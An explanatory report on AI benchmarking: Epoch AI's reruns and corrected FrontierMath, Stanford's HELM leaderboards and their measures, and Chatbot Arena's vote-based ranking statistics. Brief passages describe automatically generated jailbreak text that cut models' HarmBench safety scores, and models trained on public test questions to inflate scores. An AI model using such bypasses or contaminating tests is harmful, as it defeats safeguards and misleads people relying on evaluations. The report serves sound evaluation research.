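On simpler tests, companies and outsiders mostly agree. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. Epoch also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

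This is decent evidence against widespread exaggeration, but a company could have overstated its score by about 4 points and still passed the check. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, though none by as much as 3 points. GPQA Diamond is also a multiple-choice test, which leaves little room for the harness to affect scores. Some gaps were still larger. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings.

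Outside evaluations sometimes produce higher scores than the company reports. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether a model can carry out business workflows. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, each model's best result at any reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 69% and 60% for the same two models on its own implementation of the benchmark. Astra scores higher in both sets of results, but its lead is 23 points in OpenAI's and 9 in Artificial Analysis's. Comparing Sol's score from Artificial Analysis with Astra's from OpenAI would make Sol, the older model, look far better.

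### How Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis work

Epoch AI runs its tests with the Inspect framework and keeps the settings the same across models. It uses no system prompt and leaves the temperature at each API's default. It repeats the shorter tests, usually 16 times for GPQA Diamond, and publishes logs showing every answer for most of them. For FrontierMath, it publishes logs only for the public problems, because the other logs would reveal the private ones.

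Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how that benchmark is run. A model can reason and run Python code, then submits a short program that returns its answer. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and after 660,000 the harness makes it submit. A company that allows more tokens or several attempts is giving its model the same test with more computation on each problem.

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. To limit that bias, Epoch adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether they are good or bad. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable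 5.1 scored 167, in the same month that OpenAI called Astra the best model yet in that field.

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. It lists about $48 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. But it also works for companies whose models it evaluates. It tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and its projects for OpenAI in 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and access to data. It gives the size of most of its grants but not of its company contracts, so readers can't tell how much money it would lose by upsetting OpenAI. Epoch also invests part of its funds in chip and AI shares.

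Artificial Analysis reports more of the settings behind its results. For instance, it says that one Claude Fable 5.1 result came from running the model at maximum effort in Anthropic's own coding tool, with the fallback model switched on. It also reports the cost of a task alongside the score. In its tests, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for the previous model. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

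OpenAI's table also lists a hallucination rate for Astra, 4.2%. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's is much harder to interpret. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the system card doesn't even give the number of questions.

### FrontierMath at the end of 2026

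In May 2026 Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

The errors also cast doubt on both of o3's scores. Where the stored answer was wrong, a correct solution would have received no credit, and running the test again would have repeated the mistake. Such errors were harder to catch because the problems were secret and outside mathematicians couldn't check them. Epoch has since started auditing other benchmarks through Benchmark Reviews, a project Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

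The corrected version of FrontierMath has 295 problems in its first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems. Claude Fable 5.1 is at 87.8% (36 problems), GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% (34) and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2% (30).

With so few problems left, a handful of answers can shift a score by several percentage points. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that Fable 5.1's score had fallen from 87.8% to 78%, a difference of four problems, within about three hours. It was 83% the next day and later returned to 87.8%. Sol's score fell by about one problem and recovered, while Astra's did not change.

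Other rows also changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some changes helped competitors, such as higher scores for two Claude models on a health test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimate. Reuel and Hardy said companies might rerun tests under different conditions to get a better number for marketing. The archived copies can't show which explanation is right. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what they had altered whenever they revised a score.

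Tier 4 can now barely separate the best models, and Epoch has moved on to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, so the test needs no answer key that a sponsor could see.

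## HELM: many tests and many measures under one procedure

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, was much broader than Epoch AI's re-run of o3, which checked one company's score on one benchmark. In 2022, a team of about 50 people led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) ran 30 language models from 12 organisations through the same tests with the same kind of prompt. The team published every prompt and every answer.

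Before HELM, readers often couldn't compare published scores because the makers had chosen different tests. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that the papers introducing Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model reported results on entirely different datasets. Several commercial models had no public results. Even counting tests that other researchers ran later, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests, or about three of them. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

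### Choosing the tests

Each test in HELM is called a scenario, and it pairs a use for a language model with a dataset that represents that use. A scenario has a task, a language and a domain (what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when). Answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English is one scenario, and spotting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt is another.

There are far too many combinations to test. To choose the tasks, HELM's designers started from the subject areas of a 2022 conference on language processing and kept the six tasks that ordinary users would meet directly: question answering, search, summarising, judging whether a review is positive, detecting toxic comments, and a mixed group of sorting tasks such as routing bank customers' queries. Sixteen core scenarios cover these tasks, and 26 targeted scenarios each isolate a skill or a risk, such as reasoning,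 repeating copyrighted text or writing disinformation.

HELM starts from a map of possible uses, which makes its gaps visible. Its designers acknowledged that the first version left out languages other than English, tasks such as writing advertising copy, and any measure of how well people and models work together. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering, so a model that is good at answering questions has a large advantage in any overall ranking.

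In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) accept that choosing tests is a value judgement. They write that benchmarks "set the agenda and orient progress", and they invited other researchers to add scenarios. Readers with different priorities can also skip the overall ranking and look up single scenarios, which works reasonably well if HELM includes the one they need.

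### Seven measures

Most benchmarks measure little besides accuracy. The HELM team collected a long list of desirable qualities from AI conferences and kept those that a tester can measure using only a model's inputs and outputs. The team excluded privacy because it depends on how the makers built the model.

| Measure | What HELM calculates |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of right answers, or the overlap with a reference answer where wording can vary |
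| Calibration | How closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst version of each question after small changes such as typos |
| Fairness | The same after changes of dialect, or of the race or gender of people mentioned, plus accuracy gaps between groups where the data identify them |
| Bias | How unevenly a model's text mentions different groups or links them to stereotyped words |
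| Toxicity | The share of outputs that an automatic detector, the Perspective API, flags as toxic |
| Efficiency | Energy and carbon emissions for training, and time taken to answer |

Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, it assigns its answers an average probability of 0.9 but gets only 40 right, or 80%. On the other 50, the average probability is 0.6 and it gets 30 right, or 60%. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is their average, 0.05. HELM uses ten equal groups instead of two.

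The bias measure counts words. In an example from the paper, a model's outputs contain five male words and two female ones. The shares are 5/7 and 2/7, each 0.214 away from an even split, so the bias score is 0.214. A model that accurately summarised news about a men's football team would do badly on this measure. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same inputs than for judging one model alone.

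The team covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of a core scenario and a measure. Most of the missing pairs make no sense, such as toxicity on a multiple-choice test where the model writes no text of its own.

### How the measures relate

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across the 30 models. Part of this correlation results from HELM's method, which mostly measures robustness and fairness as accuracy on slightly altered questions.

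Small changes to the text sharply lowered some models' accuracy. TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% with typos and similar changes. Meta's OPT was about equally accurate at spotting toxicity in comments mentioning Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%). After small changes to the text, its score fell to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people and 24.3% on those mentioning White people. So a trivial change made a correct answer wrong on more than 40% of the comments mentioning Black people.

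The relationship between calibration and accuracy varied by test. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, but better calibrated on a set of elementary science questions.

BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb, without giving any evidence. Only three models got more than 40% of BBQ right, and they were also the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would have put these three at the top without showing their bias.

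Some of HELM's accuracy scores turned out to be poor measures. HELM scores summaries automatically by comparing them with reference summaries from the datasets. Bommasani and colleagues report that people who rated both preferred the models' summaries. Models trained on those datasets got high automatic scores, but people rated their summaries below those of models that had seen only a few examples in the prompt.

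### One prompt for every model

HELM's standard prompt gives a model five solved examples and then the question, a method called few-shot prompting. The designers knew that more elaborate prompts could produce higher scores, but they chose simple ones to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language without needing prompts tailored to each one.

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra shows why a common method matters. According to Stanford CRFM, Google reported 90.04% on MMLU using a method that has Gemini reason before it answers, but compared this with a GPT-4 score from ordinary five-example prompting. With five examples, Gemini scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

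But a uniform prompt can favour some models, as the choice of harness did on MMLU. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible answer had its own prompt, but 30.2%, not far above guessing, when one prompt listed all the answers. Liang and colleagues call the lack of a single best format a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation.

CRFM's 2024 re-run of MMLU on 25 models gives some idea of how much a standard prompt lowers a model's score. Six of the results are below, in per cent.

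| Model | Weights | Maker's score | HELM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Closed | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Open | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 60.1 | 56.6 |

No gap was larger than 5 points, but all eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their makers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open models, 13 scored higher than reported.

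One explanation is that the prompt suited the closed models poorly, since most of them were built for conversation. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until CRFM added an instruction to answer with a single letter, and Anthropic's interface for Claude 2 rejected the standard prompt. The makers may also have tested under more favourable conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and Google's PaLM 2 paper reported results from internal versions that outsiders couldn't use. The two columns of scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

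HELM is also strict about answer format. On HELM Lite, a smaller version of the suite, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, acknowledge that verbose models sometimes lose points for correct answers in the wrong format, but defend the penalty because format matters when another program has to read the output. That is a good reason for people building software, but format matters little to someone who just wants to ask questions.

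### Mean win rate

An overall ranking needs a way to combine scores in different units, such as the share of right answers and the overlap between two texts. HELM's original answer was the mean win rate. For each scenario, it takes the share of the other models that a model beats, and then averages these shares:

mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ (number of models beaten on a scenario)/(M − 1)

where S is the number of scenarios, M is the number of models, and the sum runs over all scenarios.

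The result depends on which other models are in the comparison. In this invented example, A and B tie until C joins them.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.40 | – | 0.25 |

On scenario 1, C lands between the other two, so A beats both rivals and B beats neither. On scenario 2, B beats both and A beats only C. A is now clearly ahead, though neither A nor B has changed. If C had scored 0.70 and 0.55 instead, B would have come out ahead by the same margin. (New entries can shift the order on Arena as well.)

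Mean win rate also ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.50. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure means nothing in isolation, but they preferred it because an average of different kinds of scores is hard to interpret.

The problem also occurs with real scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) analyzes the HELM scores of 37 models and shows that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first.

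### The later boards

HELM Lite, released in December 2023, added medicine, law and translation but dropped most of the seven measures. The team left out the altered questions because robustness and fairness had followed accuracy so closely. They left out calibration because outsiders could no longer get the probabilities needed to calculate it from many newer models. A company can therefore stop outsiders from measuring something by changing what its interface returns.

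Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) created a separate safety leaderboard, *HELM Safety*, to set a common standard because developers mostly reported results on a narrow selection of safety tests. They cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. *HELM Safety* tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first.

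GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B graded the answers for four of the five benchmarks. Both were also among the 24 models tested, so each helped grade its own answers. The choice of graders was limited because some models refused to grade some answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of one set of harmful answers, mostly because of refusals.

The team also ran HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with automatically generated text added to get past the models' safeguards. Across nine models, safety scores fell by 25.9% on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.633 to 0.281, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.981 to 0.879. A high score on the plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. Kaiyom and colleagues state that their leaderboard cannot show that any model is safe.

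HELM Capabilities followed in March 2025. It tested 22 models on one dataset for each of five abilities: knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. Stanford CRFM chose the datasets partly because they were recent and the best models still had room to improve on them. Stanford CRFM's software guide, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, also mentions leaderboards for fields such as medicine and finance.

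Stanford CRFM released HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long inputs, in September 2025. It had found that the long-input results published by model makers weren't comparable. One test, MRCR, asks a model to find, for example, the sixth riddle about cars in a long conversation. OpenAI had used its public version of MRCR, while Google had tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version that outsiders couldn't get. Meta hadn't specified which version of a simpler search test it had used for Llama 4. Amazon had published no long-input results for Nova Premier.

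HELM Safety, Long Context and the later Arabic board rank models by average score instead of win rate. A model's average doesn't change when another model is added, but averaging brings back the problem of combining unlike scores. The table below shows the top five models on Long Context by average score, with the mean win rate each would have on the same results against the other 10 models listed, counting a tie as half a win.

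| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first either way, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Tests with widely varying scores affect the average most. On one question-answering test the models range from 0.56 to 0.88, while on summarising novels they range only from 0.110 to 0.176. Scoring best rather than worst on the summarising test adds 0.013 to a model's mean score.

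Neither method can reliably order the four models below GPT-4.1. CRFM used only 100 questions per test, so each of the four mean scores has a standard error of about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.011 gap between second and fifth place.

HELM Arabic (December 2025) raises a question about independence because Stanford CRFM produced it with Arabic.AI, whose own model, LLM-X, had the highest mean score and led on six of the seven benchmarks. Outsiders can check the result, since the questions are public and anyone can inspect the answers, but a partner may influence the choice of tests and settings. The leaderboard tests models with extended reasoning switched off where possible and excludes models that always reason, so it may also understate what some of LLM-X's rivals can do.

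### Public questions and the cost of running them

Almost all of HELM's questions come from public datasets, and a uniform procedure does not prevent a model from benefiting if it has already seen them. Liang and colleagues said in 2022 that they had only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models were, and listed the evidence they had. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained "cheating" models on the test questions of all ten HELM Lite scenarios, which was possible because the questions are free to download.

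Changing the questions can help, but small changes may not be enough. The novels in HELM Long Context come from a dataset in which the main characters are renamed. One passage is recognisably from Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, with Mrs Ramsay renamed Mrs Bronwyn. A model that had memorised the novel could probably still recognise it from the rest of the text.

One benefit of openness is that anyone can look for wrong answer keys and scoring errors, which outsiders couldn't do with FrontierMath's secret questions.

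Cost was a problem from the start. The 2022 evaluation took 4,939 runs and about 12 billion tokens. Testing the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of GPU (AI chip) time. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs donated credits for testing their models, Anthropic and Microsoft gave access to models closed to the public, and Google contributed money. HELM therefore relied on the goodwill of companies it was evaluating, although it published every answer, which made favouritism easier to detect.

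Much of this computation may have been unnecessary. The analysis in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* found that a small fraction of the examples could give nearly the same ranking. In June 2025, Stanford CRFM added a way to choose those examples for each model. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty:

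chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 98% chance on one of difficulty −3. The easy question reveals little, since the model will almost certainly get it right. The software therefore keeps picking questions whose difficulty is close to its current estimate of the model's ability, and updates the estimate after each answer. CRFM worked out the difficulties from the results of 183 models on over 78,000 questions. The method assumes that questions that were hard for those models will also be hard for new ones. That assumption may be wrong if a new model has trained on some of the questions.

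### Maintenance mode

HELM stopped adding results to its leaderboards in 2026, so they have no scores for later releases such as GPT-6 Astra. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards remain online, and volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June as their time allows.

The volunteers still accept fixes for serious bugs and code that adds widely used models and tests. They warn that existing tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or withdraw old models, and advise users to check that everything still runs. According to the policy, anyone who needs active support should consider another open-source evaluation framework.

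Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat HELM's tests on it. But they can still read the prompts and answers HELM published to check how the model got its score, which they can't do when a company announces only a percentage.

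## Chatbot Arena: how votes become a ranking

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote between two unnamed models' answers. Unlike HELM, the site has no fixed list of questions for developers to look up in advance.

LMSYS, a research group based at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes on 24 April 2023. About a week later, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first ranking, based on 4,700 votes on nine open models. The group wanted to compare answers that a program could not easily mark, such as advice or a short story. The method also had to rank a new model after relatively few votes and work without testing every possible pair of models.

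LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, ranked first. Hiding the models' names and using outside voters gave some protection against favouritism, but the evaluation was not fully independent.

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes in its text ranking. The nine original models are all near the bottom, in the same order as in the first week except that Alpaca and an OpenAssistant model have swapped places. The first ranking was good for one based on 4,700 votes, but its scores were spread over 311 points, which made the models easier to rank than the current top ten, whose scores fit within 26.

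### One battle

In a Chatbot Arena battle, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and sees their answers side by side. One user in 2023, for example, asked for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs. The user can vote for one of the answers, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and picks two new models for the next battle.

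Users compare two answers instead of scoring each out of ten because different people would use the scale differently. One person might give the answers 6 and 7 and another 8 and 9, but both think the second is better.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. Users can get around this by asking a model who made it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says Arena now uses a language model to detect such prompts, which account for less than 4% of votes. Arena also limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has discarded votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns.

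### Why LMSYS gave up Elo

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. LMSYS therefore started with Elo, the rating system used in chess, which takes the opponent's strength into account. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

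After each game, both ratings move towards the actual result:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the change.

The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and K is 32. If A wins the first battle, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and B loses 16. If A wins the first ten battles and B wins the next ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead. Reversing the order of the same 20 votes puts A about 130 points ahead instead.

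In chess, recent games should count more because players improve or decline. Most language models don't change after release, so an early vote is as informative as a late one.

LMSYS tried to keep Elo. A smaller K made the ratings steadier, but good new models took longer to climb the ranking. LMSYS then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results. This produced stable ratings, but the margins of error were too wide because they included noise from the order of the votes.

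In December 2023 the group switched to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the change, explains that this method uses the same prediction formula but fits all the scores at once to the full history of votes, so the order of the votes makes no difference. The ranking barely changed, but the margins of error now reflected how many votes each language model had.

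Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) later tested four ranking methods on the same crowdsourced data. They found that the choice of method and the way a leaderboard implements it can both change the results, and that Elo was especially sensitive to its settings.

Bradley–Terry relies on the assumption that each model stays the same, but companies can update a hosted model without telling anyone. LMSYS had been combining the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Users may have preferred the older version, but the mix of users may also have changed over the summer, and the older version had never faced the newest models. LMSYS put it back online to collect fresh votes, and after about 1,000 of them it was still doing well.

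### Fitting the scores

Arena computes the scores with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each battle becomes a row of data with a 1 for one model, a −1 for its opponent, a 0 for every other model, and the result. The software then looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It does this by minimizing the total penalty, where each vote adds −ln(p) and p is the probability of that vote's result under the scores.

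Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles. If the two scores are equal, p is 0.5 for every vote and the penalties add up to 69.3. With A 100 points ahead the total is 65.3, and with A 200 points ahead it is 68.9. The best gap is about 100 points, which for two models can also be calculated directly:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100

If B also beats C in 64 of 100 battles, B leads C by about 100 points, and A leads C by about 200. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even though there have been no battles between them.

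Arena needs such predictions because 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs. Voters will never compare many of those pairs, because Arena retired one model before the other existed.

The 76% could be badly wrong, because Bradley–Terry describes each model's strength with a single number. If C actually beat A in 64 of 100 battles, the three models would form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. With the same number of battles for each pair, all three would get the same score, and the formula would predict 50% for every pair.

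Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 500 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so Arena has to fix the scale by convention. This makes it risky to compare scores from different dates. GPT-4 Turbo led the December 2023 ranking with 1,217 points. The same version had 1,313 in November 2026, when it was more than 200 points behind the leader. Arena's methods, its users and the other models had all changed by then, but GPT-4 Turbo hadn't improved.

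### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so LMSYS counted each one as half a win and half a loss. This makes models look closer together than they would if ties were left out. Suppose model A wins 48 battles against model B, loses 27 and ties 25. Counting the ties gives A 60.5 wins out of 100 and a lead of 74 rating points. Leaving them out gives A 48 wins out of 75, or 64%, and a lead of 100 points.

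Arena also publishes a ranking that leaves ties out. In mid-November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 204 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, in the ordinary ranking and 288 points ahead in the ranking without ties. Ties made up 23% of Gemini 4 Carbon's votes and 32% of Claude 3 Opus's.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises Arena's approach for failing to model ties properly. Under the half-win rule, two models that tie every time look the same as two models that each win half their battles. The statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper had proposed a solution in 1967. In their version, a model must beat its opponent by more than some threshold t, or the result is a tie:

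chance that A wins = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A + t)/400))

If two models have equal scores and the threshold is 100 points, each wins 36% of their battles and the other 28% are ties. The software can estimate both the scores and the threshold from the votes.

### Uneven sampling

Arena doesn't pair its models purely at random. In the first week, LMSYS favoured pairs that it expected to be strong, then switched to giving every pair an equal chance. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's founding paper, tested a rule that favours the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. To estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and the new rule needed 4,400. The reduction was much smaller for the models' scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

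Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, says that public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but that new and leading ones may appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it enters the ranking. (Separate rules cover unreleased models.)

A model's score can depend on which opponents it faced, because Bradley–Terry doesn't describe the votes perfectly. If it did, uneven pairing would make some scores less precise but wouldn't bias them. Suppose B and C have the same score, fixed by their long records against other models. A new model, A, wins 70% of its battles against B but only 40% against C. If A faces both equally often, it wins 55% of its battles overall and scores 35 points more than they do. If 900 of its 1,000 battles are against B, it wins 67% and scores 123 points more.

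Arena corrects for this by giving each battle a weight inversely proportional to how often that pair of models is compared. In this example, each battle against B gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each battle against C gets 1/0.1. The two groups of battles then have the same total weight, and A's lead returns to 35 points.

The correction makes the score noisier because half of A's result now depends on 100 votes. The 1,000 battles are about as informative as 340 split evenly between B and C. When Arena improved its weighting in July 2025, it reported wider margins of error and expected more ties in the ranking.

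Arena says in its policy that the weights keep scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. That claim is too strong for pairs of models that have never been compared, because there are no votes to weight. For those pairs, the scores still depend on the Bradley–Terry formula being roughly right.

The regression can correct for other influences too. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. It found that users in these battles favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, which estimates its size in points and removes it from the scores. (Arena uses the same method for style control, an adjustment for length and formatting.)

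Even a small bias can matter at the top of the ranking. If users chose the left-hand answer 52% of the time when the models were equally good, being on the left would be worth 14 points. Most of this advantage would cancel out over many battles if each model appeared on the left half the time.

### How precise the scores are

The margin of error on a score follows from the formula for sampling error. For two evenly matched models, 1,000 votes give a win rate with a 95% margin of ±3.1 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the margin on the score is about 22 points. With 27,000 votes, it is about 4 points.

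The table compares this rule of thumb with margins that Arena published for four models in November 2026.

| Votes | Rule of thumb | Arena's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 819 | ±24 | ±21 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 26,806 | ±4 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2 | ±3 |

The rule works well, considering that it ignores ties, weights and uncertainty about the opponents' scores. Ties make the real margins narrower, while the other two make them wider.

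Arena originally calculated its margins of error by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a new sample from the existing votes, in which some votes appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the scores each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives almost the same margins with much less computation. Both methods measure only chance variation in the votes. If Arena's users want different things from the public at large, collecting more votes from them won't make the ranking reflect what the public wants.

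These were the ten highest-scoring models on 18 November 2026. The fourth column shows how often Gemini 4 Carbon should beat each model, counting ties as half a win.

| Model | Score | Votes | Leader's predicted result | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | – | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 51% | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 52% | 1–8 |
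| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 53% | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 53% | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 53% | 3–11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 53% | 3–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 54% | 3–14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 54% | 4–20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 54% | 4–21 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Meta's Muse Wonder by 15 points, so it should score 52% in battles between the two, counting a tie as half a win. If 23% of their battles are ties, Carbon would win about 409 out of 1,000, lose 365 and tie 226. A user who tried both models on a few dozen prompts would have little chance of noticing the difference. Establishing a 15-point gap between two models with 95% confidence would take about 4,100 votes for each.

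The top of the ranking also changes quickly. Four days later, Arena had added Gemini 4 Neon, which tied with Muse Wonder at 1,512, and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 1,502.

### Ranks when margins overlap

LMArena (2025), as Arena then called itself, introduced its current ranking method in November of that year. Every model gets a unique rank based on its score alone, plus a range of ranks that it could plausibly have. Arena defines the two ends of the range as follows:

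best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Gemini 4 Carbon's score could be anywhere from 1,516 to 1,536. Its best possible rank is 1, because no other model has a lower limit above 1,536. Its worst possible rank is 3, because two other models, Gemini 4 Argon (1,527) and Muse Wonder (1,517), have upper limits above 1,516.

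The method in the founding paper gave each model only its best rank. Under that rule, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder would all have ranked first, so both Google and Meta could have advertised a number one model. Chiang and colleagues chose the rule because it was unlikely to rank any model too low. But a model with few votes and a wide margin of error could rank far too high.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap. The margins of Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder overlap by one point, but both scores are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. The margin on the gap between them is therefore about √(10² + 6²), or 12 points. The actual gap is 15 points, which is statistically significant by the usual standard for a single comparison. But a ranking of hundreds of models involves thousands of comparisons,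 and a few gaps will look significant by chance. Chiang and colleagues therefore used wider margins to rank models, designed to cover all the true scores at once.

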